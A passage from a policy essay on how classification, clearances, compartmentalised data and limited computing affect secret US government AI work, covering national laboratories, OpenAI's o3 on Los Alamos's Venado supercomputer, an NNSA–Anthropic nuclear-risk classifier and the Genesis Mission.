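The contractor figures are more relevant to an AI program that hires from industry. In *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026), ClearanceJobs points out that the council's processing averages include very large numbers of military recruits.

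Foreign citizens normally can't get a clearance. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, allows an exception for someone with special expertise if the agency has a compelling reason and can investigate the person's previous ten years. The exception covers only specific projects, and the person may see only what the United States would release to their home country. A program could therefore hire a British specialist much more easily than a Chinese one. Many researchers at American AI labs come from abroad, so this restriction may matter more than the wait for a clearance.

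### Computing capacity

Agencies reveal little about their classified computing. Oracle says it operates ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, and that its services extend to Top Secret and special access work (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). These claims don't show how many AI processors the regions contain or whether researchers can use them. In his memorandum, Hegseth promised substantial investment in computing, but said the department and other agencies still had to work out technical standards for new secure data centers.

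There is slightly more evidence about demand. In May 2026, DefenseScoop quoted Stanley as saying that network use had risen fourfold and that tasks carried out by AI agents used 894 million tokens (word fragments) a day. At that rate, it would take about 30 years to process ten trillion tokens, a plausible amount for training a large model. The figure therefore shows that soldiers were using AI heavily, but not that the networks could support a large training run.

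Stanley also said that he lost sleep only over making sure the military never runs out of compute, according to S2i2's *From Frontier Models to Frontline Networks*. If researchers share machines with military users, they could lose access during a war, when the government most wants their results.

### Pooled data and compartments

Compartments are hard to maintain when many people use one model. Training a model on all of an agency's files mixes what it learns from every document into the same weights. Nobody knows how to find the weights that correspond to one report and reliably lock them for some users. Anyone who can question the model might therefore get information they aren't authorized to see.

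German gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company. An analyst who covers Iraq doesn't need to read what secret sources report about Chinese military technology. But if the agency had trained her AI assistant on everything, she could ask it for the real names of those sources.

An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but many people have access to several. With ten compartments there are 1,023 possible combinations, and each combination in use might need its own model. Each of those models would also learn from less data.

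The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the secrets out of the model's weights:

1. Staff convert documents into a searchable library that only people with the right access can use.
2. When someone asks a question, the system searches only the libraries open to that person.
3. It gives the relevant passages to a commercial model on a secure server.
4. The model uses them to write an answer. Many systems then delete the question and the answer.

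Microsoft had a related concern when it designed its isolated service. William Chappell, the executive in charge, did not want the model to learn from users' questions and later reveal them, according to *Microsoft creates a generative AI service for U.S. spy agencies*.

Retrieval protects compartments but gives up much of what pooled training could offer. The model can quote reports, but it doesn't gain the familiarity with a subject that training on thousands of them might provide. It also can't connect a report in one library to a puzzle it explains in another. When the model gives a wrong answer, an engineer who isn't allowed to read the library can't easily tell whether the search found the wrong passage or the model misread the right one.

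The money is easier to estimate than the lost research. Nicolas Chaillan, founder of the platform Ask Sage, told German that the market for such infrastructure was probably about $2 billion. Ask Sage has 14,000 government teams as subscribers, and the analytics company BigBear.ai agreed to buy it for $250 million. Agencies would have spent some of that money on AI services even without compartments, so it isn't all a cost of secrecy.

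A model that uses retrieval can still draw sensitive conclusions. Garrett Lee, who sells security software for Broadcom, gives a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, all properly protected. If someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, it could produce an assessment more sensitive than any of its sources. Officials may already classify such combinations, but a model could produce them faster than anyone can review them.

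Pentagon leaders have started to loosen the rules on data. Hegseth's memorandum lets the department's AI office release any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a request from the office must justify the refusal within seven days. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated classification procedures slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. He ordered a pilot in which AI tools will help officials make classification decisions, with a limited version due within 180 days.

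These memorandums are unusually direct official admissions that restrictions on data hinder the department's own work, but neither includes measurements, and both men were arguing for their own reforms. Wider access also increases the amount of information a spy can steal.

### What agencies have that labs lack

Agencies have data that no lab can buy. Hegseth counts two decades of operational data from military and intelligence work among America's main advantages in AI, but calls this advantage meaningless if developers can't use the data. For a model that interprets radar signals or intercepted messages, this data could help more than a clever training method. It would probably help much less with mathematics or programming, where commercial labs have plenty of material.

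Agencies can also test tools in real operations. MeriTalk reports that Captain Ryan Hetrick's team built an AI agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, beside the soldiers who needed it, and cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. Stanley (2026) told Congress that a current operation was showing the value of AI in war and that the remaining question was how to extend it to three million users. Working this closely with users partly makes up for having fewer testers than a public product. However, developers mostly learn how to build tools around an existing model this way, and less about how to train a better one.

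Legal authority is a mixed advantage for classified government AI work. The Pentagon can waive some of its own rules, offer special pay to attract specialists and insist on contracts that permit any lawful use. It can also exclude a supplier, but when it excluded Anthropic, it lost the use of Claude, one of the few models approved for its classified networks. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were illegal, and a second case was still open in September.

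### Programs outside the public record

All of this evidence is American, and it comes from programs that officials chose to discuss. Most of the acknowledged work adapts commercial models, although research centers such as Los Alamos, Livermore, Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE also do AI research. Delays could be quite different in a country with other vetting rules or a state-run AI industry.

Hegseth's memorandum mentions special initiatives in classified annexes, so the public version of the strategy is incomplete. An agency could be training its own models with excellent staff and plenty of processors, or it could have tried and failed. Nobody can judge unacknowledged programs from this record, or even tell whether they exist. The approval times are an especially poor guide, since a program with its own developers, computers and approving officials might avoid most of the wait.

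## National laboratories and federally funded research centers

If the US government trained its own models in secret, a national laboratory would be a natural place to do it. Los Alamos already has supercomputers, weapons data and thousands of cleared staff. It also does open and secret research on one site, so a physicist there can work on a classified problem and a journal article in the same week. Secrecy should hinder these researchers less than those who do only classified work, because they stay involved in open research.

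### Ownership, contracts and clearances

The Department of Energy owns Los Alamos, and a contractor manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The contractor was Los Alamos National Security in 2009, according to Hockaday's *Briefing Book for 2009 Weapons Science Capability Review* (2009), and is now Triad National Security. Most of the scientists stay when the contractor changes. Because the contractor employs them, the laboratory doesn't have to use civil service pay scales.

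Most of the department's laboratories are also FFRDCs. Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Department of War, is another, and the non-profit MITRE runs several more. Federal contracting rules give these centers more access to government data, and to companies' confidential data, than an ordinary contractor gets. In return, the centers may not compete with companies for ordinary federal contracts. These rules should help a secret AI project, because a company risks less by showing its model to an FFRDC than to a rival.

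Open work on the same site also reduces the time lost waiting for a clearance. A new recruit to a wholly secret program can do very little during the eight months or so that a Top Secret clearance takes. At a laboratory, she can start on an unclassified project. If half of her work there helps the secret program, that program loses about four months of her work instead of eight. Some people who could never get a clearance, such as many foreign citizens, can also contribute through unclassified work.

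### How people, papers, code and models cross over

People cross the boundary between classified and open research most easily. In March 2009, a panel of ten, seven of whom worked at universities, spent three days reviewing weapons science at Los Alamos. According to Hockaday's briefing book, they heard classified and unclassified talks and had to leave phones and thumb drives outside the security fence. One member, Marvin Adams, had worked in Livermore's weapons program for six years before becoming a professor at Texas A&M. Ten of his doctoral graduates had held staff jobs at NNSA laboratories. People like these carry, in both directions, the kind of tacit knowledge that the laser builders Collins studied could get only through personal contact.

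The members' careers also show how limited this kind of outside view can be. Another member had spent years in Livermore's laser fusion program, and a third chaired one of Livermore's review committees. They were independent of the project under review but came from the same small professional community.

A paper needs a review before it can leave Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory has its own Classification Office, whose head, Diana Hollis, credits the Manhattan Project's success to "a true classification culture" in the laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023). According to Manley's *Secret science* (1950), scientists themselves settled conflicts between security and openness in the early years. This evidently did not spare authors the wait, since Manley wrote for those who had to stand by helplessly while officials reviewed their papers.

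Staff can bring public code into a classified system after a security check, but code they write inside needs a release review before it can leave. Teams therefore have a good reason to write as much as they can outside the system and add only the secret parts inside. AI models are harder to bring out than code, because any secrets in their training data stay in the weights.

### Conferences, journals and reviewers behind the fence

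Westwick's *Secret Science* (2000) describes how scientists in the national laboratories adjusted to the Cold War by forming a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. This community gave cleared researchers substitutes for the audience, critics and credit from colleagues that Merton and Polanyi thought secrecy would take away. Managers still took these needs seriously in 2009, when the Los Alamos panel spent 75 minutes on publication, peer review and recognition.

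The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) provides the best evidence on how well the substitutes work. Each of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) took part in about 800 reviews a year of nuclear weapons or the science behind them. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about half were internal, a quarter included someone from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and a quarter included someone from outside it. The committee called the process "healthy and robust".

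Two of its examples are especially relevant to secrecy. In the first, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in a safety feature of a weapon's arming and firing system. Sandia's staff and in-house reviews had missed it. In the second, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much plutonium aging mattered, and both adopted an approach suggested by someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience.

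Classified review worked in these cases because the laboratories let in people with unusual backgrounds, whom strict need-to-know rules would probably have excluded. But the laboratories chose the examples, and nobody can count the errors that every reviewer missed. The committee was judging confidence in the weapons rather than the speed of research, and it noted that reviews take substantial staff time.

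Los Alamos and Livermore each have a true rival whose scientists hold security clearances, an advantage few secret programs share. The two laboratories use different computer codes and physics models. When their answers disagree, they work out why, and both improve. Under an arrangement that began in 2008, each laboratory's director can ask a team at the other to assess his or her weapons independently. The team reports only to the director who requested the assessment, and no funding depends on the result.

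An earlier competition to design a replacement warhead went less well. The two teams criticized each other's designs in a large meeting in front of defense officials. Both designs improved, but the National Academies found that the criticism caused resentment that had not faded by 2015. A government funding two secret AI teams would do better to have them compare results in private first.

Sandia has no full counterpart in the United States, and outsiders only occasionally joined its reviews of components. A secret AI program at a single laboratory would be in a similar position, but it could test much of its own work, just as Sandia can test most of its hardware.

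Some observers worried that exchanging staff and sharing codes would make Los Alamos and Livermore too similar to catch each other's mistakes. But moving staff also spreads tacit knowledge, so a program has to choose how much independence to give up for faster learning. The right balance may be different for AI, since tests often reveal a wrong idea about training within days.

The classified community seems to be a fairly good substitute for open science in nuclear weapons research, because most Americans who know the subject in depth have clearances. A much smaller share of deep learning experts have them. Most work at companies or universities, so a secret AI conference would attract only a small part of the field, and probably few of the people who train the strongest models.

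According to an account republished on the website of the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, many Los Alamos and Sandia scientists felt cut off from mainstream research once they began classified projects. Some academics refused to send them preprints. Most of the scientists regretted that their secret research did nothing to advance their disciplines. The group's opposition may have influenced its choice to republish the account, but the refusal to share preprints is worrying for AI because outsiders may stop sharing work with a secret laboratory even if its own rules let its staff read everything.

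Some classified work is eventually published. *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) describes two collections in *Weapons Review Letters*, a classified Los Alamos journal. Of the 46 papers on the Manhattan Project's experiments, 23 also appeared in a public journal, as did 14 of the 35 on early fusion research, or about 46 percent overall. The share for current weapons research is presumably much lower, because these papers mostly review work from the 1940s and 1950s and their authors hoped to publish what they could. The editors of the fusion collection wrote that much of its technical history had never been reported before, so those results took about 70 years to reach other scientists.

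### OpenAI's model on Venado

The Los Alamos supercomputer Venado provides the clearest public example of a leading commercial model running on a laboratory's classified network. The supercomputer opened in April 2024 and spent its first year on open science, such as predicting how materials fail, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). The laboratory then moved it to a classified network, where researchers at all three weapons laboratories share it.

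*OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (Axios, 2025) reported the agreement on January 30, when OpenAI and Microsoft planned to install o1 or a related reasoning model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that o3 was running. OpenAI reportedly delivered the weights physically. The deal also included advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances, according to *OpenAI Partners with U.S. National Labs to Advance AI in National Security* (Particle.news).

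OpenAI's o3 reached the classified machine within about four and a half months of its public release that April, compared with almost 14 months for GPT-4 to reach the intelligence agencies. But the laboratory's new model was already a generation old, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the announcement.

Some knowledge also went from the laboratories to OpenAI. OpenAI lists a report that Los Alamos published on o1-preview in October 2024, and a day in February 2025 when 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tried its models. OpenAI could use both to learn what its models did badly in science. It would learn much less from failures on the classified network, because a physicist can't send the company a warhead question that o3 got wrong.

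In this project, Los Alamos is using a finished model on problems such as plutonium aging. Its staff have the weights, but, as with an open-weight model, that does not give them the knowledge to build the next one. The project therefore shows that a laboratory can install a good commercial model on an air-gapped network, but it is little evidence of how fast the laboratory would develop one.

No one has shown how much o3 speeds up the laboratory's research, either. The August announcement lists uses but no results. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said that what once took years could happen in months, but that was a forecast from a company selling the product. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that scientists told a visiting reporter in January 2026 that AI tools were approaching hard problems in unexpected ways. Their account is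 more believable than Weil's forecast, but it is still an impression.

Los Alamos ran a better test in 1943. According to Vox, Feynman and a colleague gave the same problem to a team with desk calculators and a team with IBM punched-card machines. The teams were level for two days, then the people with calculators tired and the machines pulled ahead. A similar race between physicists with and without o3 would be cheap to run. Giving some of them the newest commercial model on an open network would be even more useful, because it would show how much the older model holds them back.

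### Other laboratories and centers

Livermore makes an air gap less of a hindrance by running similar computers on both sides of it. El Capitan, which topped the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2024, does classified weapons simulations. Tuolumne, a smaller system with the same kind of processor and about an eighth of the speed, does unclassified work. Researchers can develop code on Tuolumne, with help from outsiders, and move it to El Capitan once it works. An AI team could develop its training code the same way and bring in the secret data only at the end.

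In 2024, NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's model Claude would reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Government experts could use their classified knowledge to test the model, but they could not simply share that knowledge with Anthropic, so they gave the company a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a smaller model that flags worrying questions, and reported in August 2025 that it was right 96 percent of the time in early tests.

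This is one of the few cases with a measured result, though the company measured it itself, on artificial conversations. It also shows a way around classification that could work elsewhere, in which experts put what they knew into a form they could share and outside engineers did the remaining work. The method suits a narrow task. Writing down everything an engineer needs to know to improve a weapons model, without revealing secrets, would be much harder.

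Lincoln Laboratory took part in the secret guide-star research that later helped astronomers, so it has long experience sharing methods with open science. Its own AI computer, announced in 2025, has more than 600 graphics processors. MITRE set up a smaller one, with 256, where federal agencies can test and train models. MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a free catalog of ways to attack AI systems, which shares some of what its staff learn about security.

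Through unclassified work, the laboratories also help companies build new models. Atomic Canyon, which makes AI for the nuclear industry, trained a model from scratch on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Meta used Los Alamos National Laboratory's software and tools to produce a large set of molecular simulations for training AI models.

| Case | Into the laboratory or agency | Out of it | Finished or new model |
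|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and OpenAI | o3's weights, cleared advisers | Tests of OpenAI's models | Finished |
| Livermore | Code from the open machine to the secret one | Unclassified research | Mainly simulations |
| NNSA and Anthropic | Claude, for testing | A list of warning signs | New, but small |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Commercial processors | Guide-star methods, after 1991 | Its computer can do both |
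| MITRE | Commercial processors | Computing time for agencies, a public catalog | Both |
| Oak Ridge and Atomic Canyon | A company's training project | Computing time | New |
| Los Alamos and Meta | Nothing reported | Software and tools | Data for new models |

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy is building a shared platform for the mission that will connect supercomputers, AI models, laboratory instruments and data. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a set of slides, says the platform's "intelligence layer" will be trained on the laboratories' own datasets, so the mission includes plans to develop models as well as use them.

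Funding for Genesis grew quickly. Vox described it as a $320 million initiative when it began. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported much larger commitments that July, for work that more than 15 agencies will support. Skinner (2026) puts the total at up to $5 billion for 278 awards, an average of at most about $18 million each. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The Department of Energy has also announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners.

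With universities leading 60 percent of the projects, Genesis is mostly an open program that has some secret customers. NNSA takes part in three of the challenges that the White House described:

- design, test and certify weapon parts faster, together with the Department of War
- automate the testing of new materials for nuclear weapons
- trace nuclear material or debris to its source

Weapons researchers could benefit greatly from this arrangement. A method that a university develops for predicting how a metal cracks could go straight into a classified project, and the university researchers would not need clearances. The university would probably learn little in return. As in the earlier argument about secret programs, classified researchers can read open work without sharing their own, but here the same government pays for both sides and could insist that useful methods be shared with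 the university.

Pooled data is another problem for the Genesis platform. According to the Department of Energy, one team is turning the department's data and NNSA's into "secure, connected" resources, and the department plans to open parts of the platform to qualified researchers and companies. If the department keeps the weapons data out of shared models, Genesis will in effect be two platforms, and staff will have to transfer improvements from one to the other.

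It is too early to judge the results. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* reports that the order gave the department 270 days, until late August 2026, to show the platform working on at least one challenge. Access has improved, since a shared service called the American Science Cloud has opened to 342 organizations, according to GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research*. An evaluation would need to compare projects that use the platform with similar ones that don't. The goal of doubling the productivity of science is also hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure it.

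### Processors, pay and suppliers

The laboratories' machines are enormous by scientific standards but much smaller than those of frontier AI labs. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. In 2024, xAI opened a cluster with 100,000 processors of the same generation, about 39 times as many.

Venado would need roughly seven and a half months to train GPT-4, running nothing else. Each of its chips can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. At 40 percent of that speed, a reasonable rate for a large run, the whole machine does about 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. GPT-4 finished training in 2022. If the largest runs then grew fivefold a year, one from 2025 would need 125 times as much compute, or about 78 years on Venado.

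The national laboratories can adapt existing models and train specialized ones, but they would need far larger computers to train a frontier model. Training one on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer would take about four and a half years, and Livermore would have to stop its weapons simulations. This shortage of computing power has nothing to do with secrecy, and it would probably delay a secret program at a laboratory more than compartmentalization would.

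Pay is a similar obstacle. The national laboratories can pay more than a government agency but can't match the equity that frontier labs offer. The national laboratories can offer unusual data, work that some people consider a duty, and the chance to publish part of that work. The chance to publish should help them recruit, as it probably did at Apple.

A laboratory that depends on a supplier also has to share some control. OpenAI wants to review every use of its models in the laboratories' nuclear security work, according to The Decoder. This may be sensible for safety, but each review could take time and requires someone at the company with a clearance. The supplier also decides whether and when to provide its next model. An open-weight model would remove that dependence but would be weaker.

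Some delays at the laboratories come from ordinary bureaucracy. Lab Manager reports that a National Academies review panel told NNSA to reduce the reporting and administrative work it demanded of laboratory leaders, and found that the laboratories' security systems no longer needed special attention. Attributing the whole difference in speed between a national laboratory and a frontier AI lab to classification would therefore overstate its effect.

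The laboratories have the most control over what they give back to outside researchers. A weapons project that finds a better way to train models on simulations could publish the method and keep the data secret, as long as the method reveals nothing about weapons. Other researchers could then improve the method, and the project could use their improvements. But this only happens if someone separates the method from the secret work and sends it for review, and a busy scientist whose managers judge her on her work on warheads has little reason to do that.
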